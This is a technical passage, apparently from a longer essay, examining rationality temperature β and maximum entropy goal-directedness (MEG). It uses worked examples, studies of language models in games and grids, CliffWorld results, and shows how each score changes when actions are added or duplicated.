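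Most estimates of β come from experimental games. In 1995, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced "quantal response equilibrium", in which every player uses logit choice. Each move's utility is its average payoff against the other players' actual strategies, so all the strategies must be consistent with one another. As β grows, the players approach a Nash equilibrium. Economists usually write λ for this β and estimate it by maximum likelihood.

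*Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) cites estimates of β between 4 and 16 from behavioural studies, including McKelvey and Palfrey's, with utilities normalised to run from 0 to 1. With the utilities of Example A, an agent with a β of 4 takes the worse action only 1.8 per cent of the time. But two moves in a game often differ by much less than the full range of payoffs. If they differ by 0.1, an agent with a β between 4 and 16 picks the better move between 60 and 83 per cent of the time.

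The paper's users value what they are choosing at around 0.005 US dollars. It therefore divides 4 and 16 by 0.005, which gives a β between 800 and 3,200 per dollar, and uses 1,000. With that β, a user offered a choice between 0.005 dollars and nothing picks the better option 99.3 per cent of the time. The conversion assumes that people are as careful with half a cent as laboratory subjects are with the largest payoff available to them. If β per dollar instead carried over from an experiment with payoffs of up to one dollar, it would stay between 4 and 16, and the user would pick the better option at most 52 per cent of the time. The published range does not show which assumption is right.

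Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same number directly tests this. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) did so with language models playing a variant of matching pennies. Row chooses Top or Bottom, and Column chooses Left or Right. In the version with the largest prize, Row earns 8u for Top against Left, 2u for Bottom against Right and u otherwise, where u is a base prize. Column earns 2u when Row earns u, and u when Row earns more.

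Write t for the probability of Top and l for the probability of Left. Top is worth u(8l − 1) more than Bottom, and Left is worth u(1 − 2t) more than Right. At the Nash equilibrium both gaps are zero, so t = 1/2 and l = 1/8. If both players have the same β, the quantal response equilibrium satisfies

ln[t/(1 − t)] = βu(8l − 1) and ln[l/(1 − l)] = βu(1 − 2t).

The base prize u appears only in the product βu. When βu = 1, Row plays Top 84 per cent of the time and Column plays Left 34 per cent. When βu = 10, these shares fall to 60 and 13 per cent. If β per dollar is a fixed trait, multiplying all the prizes by ten should move Row a long way towards the Nash equilibrium. If play stays the same instead, the fitted β must fall to a tenth of its value.

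In 2000, McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber studied the effect of payoff magnitude in games with two moves per player. Foster set the base prize at 10, 100 and 1,000 dollars for six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. For every combination of payoffs and role, he collected 480 replies from each open-weight model and 120 from each commercial one. A tenfold rise in the base prize changed no model's average share by more than 4.4 percentage points.

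This is evidence against a stable β per dollar, but the dollars were hypothetical. Foster cites a finding that people become more risk-averse as real payoffs grow, but not as hypothetical ones do. When the models reasoned before answering, they also had little room to choose Top more often, since all six already chose it in 95 to 99.7 per cent of replies in the version described above. Gemma 4, playing Column without reasoning, was not near any such ceiling. It chose Left in 20.8, 39.8 and 24.8 per cent of replies as the base prize rose, whereas a fixed β would suggest a steady fall.

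If both players have the same β, no value of β makes Row choose Top more than about 85 per cent of the time. The models chose Top more often than this, as did the human subjects in Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt's 2001 experiment, 96 per cent of whom chose Top. A single temperature therefore cannot describe such play, whatever the unit of utility.

*A theoretical framework to explain non-Nash equilibrium strategic behavior in experimental games* estimates players' temperature from the offers in one game, uses it to predict the offers in another, and reports good agreement. The data come from a Dutch experiment with 240 students, in which one player received 100 points, worth one euro, and decided how many to give to a second player. In the Dictator game the second player had to accept, while in the Ultimatum game he could refuse and leave both with nothing. A point was worth the same in both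 games, so the result does not show whether a temperature estimated at one level of stakes would predict offers at another.

Temperature can also reflect preferences that the payoffs leave out. Suppose an allocator in the Dictator game always gives away half of her 100 points. If we take her utility to be the points she keeps, her expected utility is 50, the same as if she chose how many points to give away at random. Her KL rationality is therefore 0, even though she may prefer an equal split.

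### Temperatures of language models

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) estimated β for language models in a bluffing game. Each model received a private number from 1 to 6, claimed that number or a higher one, and set a threshold for challenging its opponent's claim. The estimates per point of payoff ranged from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 (95 per cent interval 0.47 to 0.58) to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini (0.93 to 1.31), with 0.62 for DeepSeek V3, 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 and 0.85 for Gemini 2.0.

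Pechon-Elkins and Chun warn that multiplying all payoffs by s divides the fitted value by s, and they decline to compare their estimates with human ones. The result of such a comparison would depend on the range used to rescale the estimates. They put the game's payoff range at 10 points, and multiplying by 10 gives values from 5.3 to 11.1, inside the human range of 4 to 16. But their own normalisation multiplies by the average range of utilities within a single decision, which is smaller. For a model that holds a 1 in the first round, their formula gives utilities between 0.8 and 3.2, a range of 2.4. Multiplying by 2.4 gives values from 1.3 to 2.7, below the human range.

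These estimates also depend on a questionable utility formula, V. It comes from an earlier description of the game and credits players with the value they claim, which the actual game did not do. The fitted β therefore measures how strongly the models' claims followed that formula. A fixed rate of bluffing for each model predicted held-out choices at least as well as quantal response equilibrium did.

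In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Pechon-Elkins and Chun estimated β as zero for every model they could fit, even though the models did not play at random. Against a partner who cooperates, the utility formula gives defection the higher value in almost every round, but the models cooperated about nine times in ten. A negative β would be needed to fit this behaviour, and the method allowed only values of zero or more.

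A language model also has a second temperature, the sampling temperature. This setting sharpens or flattens the probability distribution from which the model draws each word or piece of a word. Pechon-Elkins and Chun kept it at 1 and point out that their estimates combine the effects of the model's preferences and this setting. If a model answers in a single draw, with log-probabilities that rise in proportion to utility, halving the sampling temperature doubles the fitted β, so a user can change the measured rationality of the same model.

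Pooling replies to different prompts can also distort β. Gemma 4 played Row without reasoning in the version of Foster's game where Row's largest prize is 4u, with a base prize of 100 dollars. It chose Top in every reply when the prompt listed Top first and in none when the prompt listed it second. Foster used both orders equally often, so the pooled share of Top was exactly 50 per cent. A β fitted to that share would be 0, the same as for a model choosing at random, even though Gemma 4 always chose the action listed first.

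### Multiplying β by the spread of V

The simplest fix is to multiply β by the range of the utilities, max V − min V. If every utility grows by a factor of a, the range grows by the same factor and β shrinks by it, so the product stays the same. Adding a constant to every utility doesn't change the product either. Multiplying by the range is equivalent to rescaling the utilities to run from 0 to 1 before computing β, as in the human estimates above. Example A scores 1.386 whether its payoffs are (1, 0) or (100, 0), and both strategies in Example B score 0.640 · 2 = 1.280. The new score violates Wolpert's first requirement, as the proof shows it must, but it still ranks strategies under a fixed V by their expected utility.

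The standard deviation of the utilities, with every action weighted equally, works in the same way. When β is small and the player is close to chance, a Boltzmann player's expected utility exceeds the average by about β times the variance of V. So β times the standard deviation is roughly the number of standard deviations by which she beats uniform choice. In Example B, this estimate is 0.523 and the actual figure is 0.490.

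The two repairs, multiplying β by the range of the utilities or by their standard deviation, can disagree about who is more rational. Suppose one player has ten actions, one worth 1 and the rest 0, and picks the best 80 per cent of the time. Her β is ln 36 = 3.58. A second player has two actions, worth 1 and 0, and picks the better one 93 per cent of the time, so his β is 2.59. Both ranges are 1, so the first player scores higher when we multiply by the range. The standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.5, so multiplying by them gives scores of 1.08 and 1.29, and the second player scores higher. Both repairs are affine invariant, so we cannot use that property to choose between them.

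Like normalised gain, the repaired score is sensitive to a single bad action, even if the player never takes it. If the worst action in Example B is worth −8 instead of 0, the β of the strategy (0, 0.6, 0.4) falls from 0.640 to 0.340, but the range rises from 2 to 10, so their product rises from 1.280 to 3.40. Multiplying β by the standard deviation instead does not help, because the score then rises from 0.523 to 1.53, a slightly larger proportional increase. Maximum entropy goal-directedness needs no such multiplier, because it measures how well the best Boltzmann distribution fits instead of reporting its β.

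### When payoffs share a real unit

Dependence on the unit is not a flaw if the unit is real. Length is meaningful even though its value in centimetres is 100 times its value in metres. If payoffs are in euros, β is measured per euro and 1/β is an amount of money. It is the gap in payoffs at which the odds of choosing the better action are e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1.

If two players are each right 80 per cent of the time, that sum is 72 cents for the one choosing between 1 euro and nothing, and 72 euros for the one choosing between 100 euros and nothing. The second player needs a hundred times as much money at stake to choose equally well, and someone hiring a purchasing manager would want to know this. Multiplying β by the range would hide this difference, since both players would then score 1.386. The repaired score is better for measuring how well each player tells her own two options apart.

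Even with money, we need some evidence that β per euro stays roughly constant before using it to predict behaviour at other stakes. Foster's results suggest that it varies for language models offered hypothetical prizes. Money also differs from utility. If the second player is rich enough to care as little about 100 euros as the first player does about one, the difference between their scores reflects their wealth rather than their judgement.

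Börner and Hoffmann (2025), in *Temperature Measurement in Agent Systems*, offer a way to make temperature a pure number. They study large groups of people who each choose between two options, such as buying or selling a share, and divide the payoffs by a constant k, the cost of information in money. They set k to one US dollar. The temperature is then 0.72 if people don't influence each other and 80 per cent of them choose an option worth a dollar more than the other. Converting both the payoffs and k to euros doesn't change this result, but setting k to one cent raises the temperature to 72. The temperature no longer has a unit, but it still depends on an arbitrary choice of k unless we can measure the cost of information separately.

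## Maximum entropy goal-directedness: scoring the fit instead of the temperature

Instead of β, we can report how much the fitted distribution helps an observer predict the agent. This gives a pure number without our having to choose a cost of information. MacDermott and colleagues call this measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. They take the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so is useful for predicting its behaviour.

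To compute it for a single decision, list every expected utility that some strategy could achieve under V. For each level, find the strategy with the most entropy that achieves it. These strategies are the Boltzmann distributions for V, with β anywhere from minus infinity to infinity. Among them, choose the distribution q that gives the agent's choices the highest average log-probability, Σ p(y) ln q(y). Then subtract the average log-probability of the same choices under uniform choice among the n actions, which is −ln n:

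MEG = Σ p(y) ln q(y) + ln n.

The q that predicts best is also closest to p in KL divergence, so it is the distribution Wolpert uses, which has the same expected utility as the agent.

### The mouse and the cheese

Example A was a simplified version of MacDermott and colleagues' mouse example, in which the mouse reaches the cheese with probability 0.8 and gets +1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. In the full version, the cheese is equally likely to be on the mouse's left or right, and the mouse sees which side it is on before moving.

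The two moves differ by 2 in utility, so the fitted distribution matches the mouse's 80/20 split when exp(2β) = 4, which gives β = ln 2 = 0.693. Its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.500. The average for a uniform prediction is ln 0.5 = −0.693, so MEG is the difference, 0.193 nats. If the mouse always reaches the cheese, the best β is infinite and the fitted distribution predicts every move with certainty. MEG is then 0 − (−0.693) = 0.693 nats, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

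With these payoffs, the fitted policy for the first mouse has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. (In AI research, a "policy" is a strategy, which may depend on what the agent observes.) The paper gives the expected utility as 0.8, which is actually the probability of getting the cheese. This error doesn't affect the score.

The calculation has to condition on what the mouse sees. The cheese is equally often on either side, so the mouse goes left half the time overall, and its choices would look random in a record that omitted the cheese's position.

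### Why the unit drops out as well

Let V' = aV + b, where a is not zero. The strategies with expected utility u under V are exactly those with expected utility au + b under V'. The same strategy among them has the highest entropy in both cases, because entropy does not depend on utility. V and V' therefore give the same candidate predictors, the same best predictor and the same MEG.

Multiplying V by a still divides the fitted β by a, but it doesn't change the fitted policy, and MEG depends only on the policy.

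The invariance disappears if we fix β in advance. Researchers who infer utilities from behaviour often set β to 1, which does no harm while they are also estimating the scale of V. MacDermott and colleagues show what happens if we plug a known V into such a model. A mouse that always reaches the cheese gets an average log-probability of −0.13 under V and −0.018 under 2V, so it appears more goal-directed merely because we doubled the numbers. They then give the MEG as 0.19 under both functions, but that value belongs to the mouse that succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Working out all the cases shows that a fixed β treats the two mice differently:

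| Mouse | β = 1, utilities V | β = 1, utilities 2V | MEG, V or 2V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reaches the cheese | −0.127 | −0.018 | 0.693 |
| Reaches it 80 per cent of the time | −0.527 | −0.818 | 0.193 |

Doubling the utilities raises the perfect mouse's score but lowers the fallible mouse's to −0.818, which is worse than the −0.693 of a uniform prediction. With β fixed at 1 and utilities of ±2, the model assigns a mistake a probability of only 1.8 per cent, so each observed mistake lowers the score sharply.

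### MEG and misfit

For a single decision, MEG has a simpler form. Since ln q(y) = βV(y) − ln Z, the average log-probability of the agent's choices is β(p·V) − ln Z. The fitted distribution has the same expected utility as the agent, so its own choices would have the same average log-probability, which is −S(q). Therefore

MEG = ln n − S(q).

The KL divergence from p to the uniform distribution, ln n − S(p), measures everything that is predictable about the agent's choices. It splits into two parts:

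ln n − S(p) = [ln n − S(q)] + [S(q) − S(p)].

The first part is MEG. The second is KL(p‖q), the misfit, which is the pattern in the choices that V leaves unexplained.

In Example B, q has an entropy of 0.975 and ln 3 is 1.099, so MEG is 0.124 for both strategies. The misfit is 0.364 for (0.3, 0, 0.7) and 0.302 for (0, 0.6, 0.4). V therefore accounts for about a quarter of the predictable part of the first strategy and slightly more of the second.

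MEG measures how much better q predicts than a uniform random guess, and it depends on p only through p·V, so a poor fit does not lower it. In Example B, a player who always takes the middle action has a MEG and a KL rationality of 0, and a misfit of the full 1.099. If we replace V by (0, 1, 0), her MEG becomes 1.099 and her misfit 0. Anyone using MEG to decide what an agent is pursuing should also report the misfit, because a large misfit suggests that some other utility function would predict better.

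Since it depends only on p·V, MEG also ranks strategies that do at least as well as chance in the same order as expected utility. For Example B the values are:

| Expected utility | KL rationality | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.305 | 0.030 |
| 1.4 | 0.640 | 0.124 |
| 1.6 | 1.060 | 0.292 |
| 1.8 | 1.724 | 0.563 |
| 2 | ∞ | 1.099 |

MEG rises with expected utility at a rate equal to the fitted β, so it rises very slowly near chance, where a small improvement is weak evidence of goal-directedness, and faster near the maximum expected utility.

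MEG gives perfect play a finite score, which removes one of the problems with β. In Example A, a player who chooses correctly nine times out of ten has a MEG of 0.368, and one who always chooses correctly has a MEG of 0.693. But MEG, like β, jumps near a tie between actions. The player who shows heads 80 per cent of the time to match her opponent's coin has a MEG of 0.193 when the opponent shows heads 51 per cent of the time, and 0 when he shows it exactly half the time. Any affine-invariant score that distinguishes between strategies must jump, because shrinking the gap between two utilities only changes the unit until the gap reaches zero.

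### Bounds and evidence

MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG lies between 0 and ln n for a single decision. If the agent makes several decisions, the upper bound is the sum of the ln n terms for each decision. Uniform choice scores 0, and a uniquely optimal policy scores the maximum.

A player who acts optimally can still score below the maximum MEG if several actions tie for best. Suppose three actions have utilities (1, 1, 0) and a player always takes the first. The best-fitting distribution is (0.5, 0.5, 0), so her MEG is ln 3 − ln 2 = 0.405. She falls 0.693 short of the maximum, ln 3, because the first two actions are equally good under V but she always takes the first. If all three actions were equally good, her MEG would be 0. I think this treats ties better than Wolpert's infinite β does, because doing well at an easy goal is little evidence of pursuing it.

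More generally, MEG is 0 whenever the agent's decisions cannot affect utility. All policies then have the same expected utility, and the most spread-out policy is uniform choice.

MEG is also the average amount that each choice adds to the log-odds that the agent is following the fitted policy rather than choosing uniformly at random. Yudkowsky's score in bits lacked a model of how an agent pursuing the goal would err, and MEG uses the Boltzmann distribution as that model.

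In practice we usually have a record of choices rather than the policy itself, so MacDermott and colleagues average over the record instead. This estimate is consistent, as they say, meaning that it approaches the true value as the record grows. But it is too high on average, not unbiased as they claim, because we fit β to the same choices that we then score. If a coin-tosser in Example A makes ten choices, her estimated MEG averages 0.053, although her true MEG is 0. With short records, it is safer to fit β on some of the choices and score the rest.

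### Optimisers and pessimisers

The invariance proof requires a to be nonzero, but a can be negative. Setting a = −1 reverses every preference and leaves MEG unchanged. A mouse that moves away from the cheese 80 per cent of the time has a MEG of 0.193, and one that always avoids it has the maximum of 0.693.

MacDermott and colleagues mention this in a footnote and defend it. They want to know how likely a policy's performance on V is to be an accident, and reliably bad performance is no more likely to be an accident than reliably good performance. This is a reasonable choice for detecting purposeful behaviour of any kind.

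It rules out plain MEG as a rationality score, however, because such a score must distinguish a player who serves V from one who works against it. The footnote also fixes this by multiplying MEG by the sign of the policy's expected utility minus that of uniform choice. The mouse that usually avoids the cheese then scores −0.193. For a single decision, this signed version ranks all strategies under a fixed V exactly as expected utility does. It is invariant only for positive a, as affine invariance requires.

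### Several decisions in a row

Most tasks for AI systems involve a sequence of decisions, so MacDermott and colleagues build the candidate policies with an algorithm from Brian Ziebart's work on inferring goals from behaviour. The algorithm works backwards from the last step, where the value Q of an action is its expected utility. At each earlier step, Q is the action's immediate utility plus the average of (1/β) ln Σ exp(βQ) over the situations that may follow, where the sum runs over the next step's actions. The policy then takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ).

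To find the best β, the algorithm compares the agent's total expected utility with that of the current candidate. It raises β if the agent does better and lowers β if the agent does worse. Average predictive accuracy is a concave function of β, so this procedure cannot get stuck at a merely local maximum.

MEG still depends on behaviour only through expected utility, now summed over all steps. The log-probability of each choice is βQ minus the logarithm of a sum over the actions available at that step. When we add these log-probabilities over a whole sequence and take the average, the logarithm for each later step cancels a term in the previous step's Q. This leaves β times the total expected utility, minus the logarithm for the first step.

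As with games of varying length, adding a constant to the utility at each step is safe only if every sequence has the same number of steps. Suppose a player chooses between two routes, with no further choices on the way. One ends after one step with a total utility of 1, and the other ends after three steps with a total of 0. Adding 1 per step changes the totals to 2 and 3, so she should now prefer the longer route.

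If she takes the short route 80 per cent of the time, her MEG is 0.193 both before and after. Only the signed version shows the reversal, falling from 0.193 to −0.193. Adding 0.5 per step makes both totals 1.5, so her MEG is 0.

MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem by defining a sequential task as one with a fixed number of steps n, so adding a constant c per step adds nc to every total. The same holds for a task that may end early if we fill the remaining time with empty steps and add the constant to those too. Both routes then last three steps, their totals rise to 4 and 3, and the preference between them stays the same.

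A variable horizon can also push the score below its lower bound of 0. Suppose a player can either stop at once or go on to a second choice between two actions, and every ending has the same utility. The policy with the most entropy over the whole task goes on with probability 2/3, because going on leads to two endings and stopping leads to one. This policy is the only candidate predictor. If the player tosses a fair coin at each choice, it predicts her actions slightly worse than a uniform policy does, so her score is −0.059. If stopping also leads to a second, meaningless choice, the policy with the most entropy is uniform again and her score returns to 0.

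### When nobody knows the utility function

An observer may suspect that a system is steering something but not know in which direction. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be influencing its users' preferences. For such cases, they define MEG as the highest value achieved by any utility function in some class. The class may contain every utility function over a chosen set of variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese.

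In that example, they count three distinct utility functions: one that favours cheese, one that favours its absence, and one that is indifferent. But their own invariance result implies that there are only two, because a negative a turns the first into the second.

The score depends heavily on which variables the utility function is defined over. If we allow any utility function over the agent's own actions, we can set V(y) = ln p(y) for every action the agent sometimes takes, much as Ortega and Braun derived utilities from behaviour. The fit is then perfect, and MEG equals ln n − S(p), which is again a score based on entropy alone and rates every predictable agent as highly goal-directed. This is why MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very informative. The utility function has to be over something that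 the actions bring about.

An observer may not need to look far ahead for those effects. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* proves that if a decision affects a later variable T only through an earlier variable S, then MEG towards S is at least as high as MEG towards T. This is because any utility function over T can be converted into one over S by giving each value of S the average utility of what follows from it. Every policy has the same expected utility under both functions, so every candidate predictor for T is also a candidate for S. An agent that pursues a result next week therefore appears at least as goal-directed towards the state of the world tomorrow as towards that result, provided that "the state" includes everything through which its decision affects next week.

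### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions of MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one square further up than it intended. The goal is worth +10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1. For the version with an unknown utility function, they trained a small neural network to assign utilities to squares.

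In one experiment, the agent made a fraction ε of its moves at random and otherwise followed the best policy. With the environment's own reward as V, MEG was 2.4 nats at ε = 0.1, 0.20 at ε = 0.5 and 0.008 at ε = 0.9. With an unknown utility function, it was 26.1, 2.9 and 0.091. Both series fall towards zero as the moves become more random, as they should, although the known-utility series rises slightly at the end, from 0.001 at ε = 0.8 to 0.008 at ε = 0.9. The cause may be incomplete convergence, or a policy slightly worse than random choice, which an unsigned score would count as goal-directed.

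The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 is more informative. At ε = 0.1 the agent follows the best policy at least nine times in ten, so its behavior is highly predictable, and the network found utilities that predict it well. But the known-utility score depends only on total expected utility, and a random move beside a cliff can lower that total a lot. A much more random policy could reach the same total, so the known-utility score is less than a tenth of the score with the network's utilities.

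In the other experiment, the agent followed an optimal policy while the goal grew from one square to four.

| Squares in the goal | MEG, environment's reward | MEG, unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

MacDermott and colleagues report that MEG for the true reward fell as the task became easier, because more policies do well on an easy task and success is weaker evidence of a goal. This decline holds up to three squares, but the score rises again at four, and the paper does not explain why. The unknown-utility score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour looks like the pursuit of a narrower goal than the one it has.

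The first row shows a weakness of the search. If the network can represent the true reward, the highest MEG over all its utility functions should be at least 37.8, but the average result was 34.3. The search can stop at a local maximum, so the method gives only a lower bound, as the paper notes.

### What the measure needs

MacDermott and colleagues note that computing MEG requires the ability to run different policies in the environment, so a log of past behaviour is not enough. They expect that MEG may be computationally intractable for large problems, and CliffWorld has only 40 squares. A strongly goal-directed agent can also get a low score if an observer measures the wrong variables or records the right ones too coarsely, so they treat a low MEG as a lack of evidence for a goal rather than proof that the agent has none.

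MEG also applies only to the situations the agent actually encounters. Imagine two robots with the same policy in every room but the first, where one turns left and the other right. If the rooms on the left require purposeful steering and the rooms on the right don't, the robots' scores can be very different, even though they would act identically in any room but the first. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that testing a system's behaviour after deliberately changing its environment might distinguish its true goals from goals that only fit its behaviour under one set of conditions.

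Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise several objections to MEG in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. In a maze with no cheese, wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese. MEG is 0 for every behaviour there, and since 0 is the highest possible score, they say that all behaviours count as equally goal-directed. This is true, but it isn't a problem for MEG, because a score of 0 means that the cheese hypothesis adds nothing to our predictions. They also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, and suggest that the result depends on how we formalise the case. But if every move leads to the same utility, uniform choice is the only candidate predictor and MEG is 0 again.

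Their objection about the precision of goals is stronger. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just relief from hunger. If these goals give its available moves the same utilities up to offset and unit, MEG is the same for all of them, and we can't tell them apart with any amount of data from this maze. We would need a maze in which the best move depends on the goal, and in the real world it is hard to list all the goals worth separating.

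Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that react to each other, which quickly makes it intractable to work out what each should do. We can still score one mouse by holding the other's policy fixed, as Wolpert does with a player's opponents, but the score is valid only until the other mouse changes its behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such measures describe how well a model fits a system rather than an objective property of the system. Someone who accepts Dennett's view of goals can agree with most of that.

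### Performance and effort

Known-utility MEG depends on p only through expected utility, so it cannot distinguish a mouse with a poor sense of smell from a lazy one. If both reach the cheese 80 per cent of the time, both score 0.193, even though the first is doing its best.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) make this complaint about earlier measures, including MEG, which Everitt helped to develop, in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They instead divide the agent's gain over random play by the largest gain that its own capabilities allow. If the mouse with the poor nose cannot do better than 80 per cent, it scores (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.5) = 1. The lazy mouse, which could always succeed, scores 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The score is negative when the agent does worse than random play, and it does not depend on the zero point or unit of utility, but it requires an estimate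 of the agent's capabilities. A score above 1 shows that the estimate was too low.

Everitt and colleagues estimated capabilities by splitting tasks into parts. In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements that it could repeat without limit. They first tested how accurately the model estimated a block's height when that was its only task, then simulated how tall its towers would be if it always measured that well. They tested eight models in March and April 2025, and newer models have since replaced all eight. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest.

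In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) discuss MEG but compare an agent directly with an optimal policy. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids towards a goal square, and recorded how many of its moves were optimal and how far its move probabilities diverged from those of the optimal policy. Accuracy fell as the grids grew larger and more cluttered, but did not change significantly when they rotated or reflected a grid.

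V and aV + b have the same optimal moves when a is positive, so these scores are affine invariant too. But the accuracy score counts every mistake equally, no matter how much value it loses. The divergence also includes some of what MEG separates out as misfit. Arghal and colleagues assume that an optimal policy chooses evenly between equally good moves, so an agent that always takes the same one of two optimal moves has a divergence of 0.216 nats even though it never makes a mistake.

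Some grids contained a key that opened nothing. When two routes were equally short and one of them held such a key, the model picked it up in 67.3 per cent of runs. If V counts only reaching the goal by a shortest path, the two routes tie, and MEG for the choice between them is 0. If V also includes a bonus for the key, and we treat each run as a single choice between the routes, MEG is 0.061 nats, however small the bonus is.

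## How each score reacts when the list of actions changes

The MEG of 0.061 nats for the useless key depends on counting two routes, one with a key and one without. If the grid had offered a second, equally short route without a key, a model choosing uniformly would have collected the key in a third of runs instead of half. The tested model, which collected it in 67.3 per cent of runs, would then have a MEG of 0.240 nats, almost four times as high, for the same behaviour under the same preferences. Affine invariance doesn't prevent this, because somebody still has to decide which actions to list and how to weight them.

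### Three changes to Example A

Suppose Example A describes a drinks machine with one button for tea, worth 1 to the player, and one for coffee, worth 0. She gets tea 80 per cent of the time. The owner can change the buttons in three ways that leave this figure alone:

- He adds a second coffee button, so the utilities are (1, 0, 0).
- He adds a second tea button, so the utilities are (1, 1, 0).
- He adds a button that gives an electric shock worth −100, which she never presses. The utilities are then (1, 0, −100).

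| Score | Original | Second coffee button | Second tea button | Unused shock button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Regret | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Normalised gain, worst-action baseline | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.998 |
| Normalised gain, uniform baseline | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.994 |
| Share of mixed strategies that do better | 20% | 4% | 36% | 0.04% |
| KL rationality, β | 1.386 | 2.079 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
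| β times the range of V | 1.386 | 2.079 | 0.693 | 140 |
| MEG | 0.193 | 0.460 | 0.044 | 0.598 |

With a second coffee button, a Boltzmann player gets tea with probability exp(β)/(exp(β) + 2). Setting this to 0.8 gives exp(β) = 8, so β = 2.079. The fitted distribution (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) has an entropy of 0.639, so MEG is ln 3 − 0.639 = 0.460. With a second tea button instead, the same 0.8 probability of tea gives exp(β) = 2. The fitted distribution (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) has an entropy of 1.055, so MEG is only 0.044.

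The percentile depends on areas within the triangle of mixed strategies over three buttons, as in Example B. With two coffee buttons, the strategies that get tea more than 80 per cent of the time fill a triangle with sides a fifth as long, so they cover 4 per cent of the area. With two tea buttons, the strategies that do so fill everything except a triangle with sides four fifths as long, so they cover 36 per cent.

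Every score in the table depends on the player's behaviour only through expected utility, so how she divides her presses between identical buttons doesn't affect any of them. But her entropy rises from 0.500 to 0.639 if she spreads her coffee presses evenly over two buttons, even though she drinks exactly what she drank before.

Expected utility failed the offset test, but both it and regret pass all three of these tests. Regret still depends on the best action in the list. If the machine gains a hot chocolate button worth 2 and she never presses it, her regret rises from 0.2 to 1.2, as it should, because she is now missing a better option.

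Changes to the list matter when we compare players who face different lists, or when two observers list the same player's options differently, but not when we rank strategies under one V and one list.

### What counting does to the scores

When V takes only the values 1 and 0, β has a simple form. Write u for the share of listed actions that are worth 1. For a player who gets the better payoff 80 per cent of the time,

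β = ln(0.8/0.2) − ln[u/(1 − u)].

The first term is the log-odds of tea in her choices, and the second is what they would be if she pressed buttons at random. A second coffee button lowers u from 1/2 to 1/3, which adds ln 2 to β. A second tea button raises u to 2/3, which subtracts ln 2. With four tea buttons and one for coffee, u is 0.8, so β, MEG and the gain over uniform choice are all 0. With five tea buttons and still one for coffee, β is −0.223, which would mean that she is choosing against her taste for tea, even though she gets it four times out of five.

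Duplicating every action the same number of times leaves u unchanged. With two buttons for each drink, β is still 1.386, MEG is still 0.193 and the gain is still 0.6. The percentile does change. The share of strategies that do better falls from 20 to 10.4 per cent, because a random mixture of four buttons is more likely than a mixture of two to be close to an even split between tea and coffee.

Wolpert notes that entropy needs a correction under relabellings of this kind, where several points in one space correspond to a single point in another. Having n equally likely copies of each outcome adds ln n to the entropy, although he says it multiplies the entropy by n. With two buttons for each drink, the player's entropy rises from 0.500 to 1.193 (0.500 + ln 2), whereas doubling it would give 1.000. MEG stays the same when every action is duplicated equally, because the logarithm of the number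 of actions also rises by ln 2.

### A disastrous option that nobody takes

Adding the shock button lowers the average utility of the actions from 0.5 to −33. A player who tosses a coin between tea and coffee then scores 0.985 on gain over uniform choice, while the player who usually gets the drink she prefers scores 0.994.

MEG also rises, but the size of the shock has little effect on it. The fitted distribution gives the shock almost no probability, so the player's MEG rises by ln 3 − ln 2 = 0.405, and would rise by the same amount if the shock were worth −1,000,000. The coin-tosser's MEG rises by almost exactly as much, from 0 to 0.405. The gap between the two therefore stays at about 0.19, whereas normalised gain nearly eliminates it.

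β stays at 1.386 because a Boltzmann player with that β would press the shock button less than once in 10^60 choices. A milder option has more effect. If the unused button gives a drink worth −1, a Boltzmann player would sometimes press it, and β has to rise to 1.724 to keep the same average. So β is most sensitive to options that are only slightly worse than the rest, and normalised gain to the most extreme ones.

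This robustness also requires the player to have done better than chance to begin with. Someone who gets tea only 20 per cent of the time, and so favours her worse drink, has a β of −1.386 on the original machine. Adding the shock button raises her β to 0.051, slightly better than chance, because her expected utility of 0.2 is far above the new average of −33.

### Red buses and blue buses

Duplicates affect β and MEG because, under the Boltzmann distribution, the ratio of the probabilities of two actions y and z is exp(β(V(y) − V(z))), whatever else is in the list. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), and the psychologist R. Duncan Luce built a theory of choice on it in 1959.

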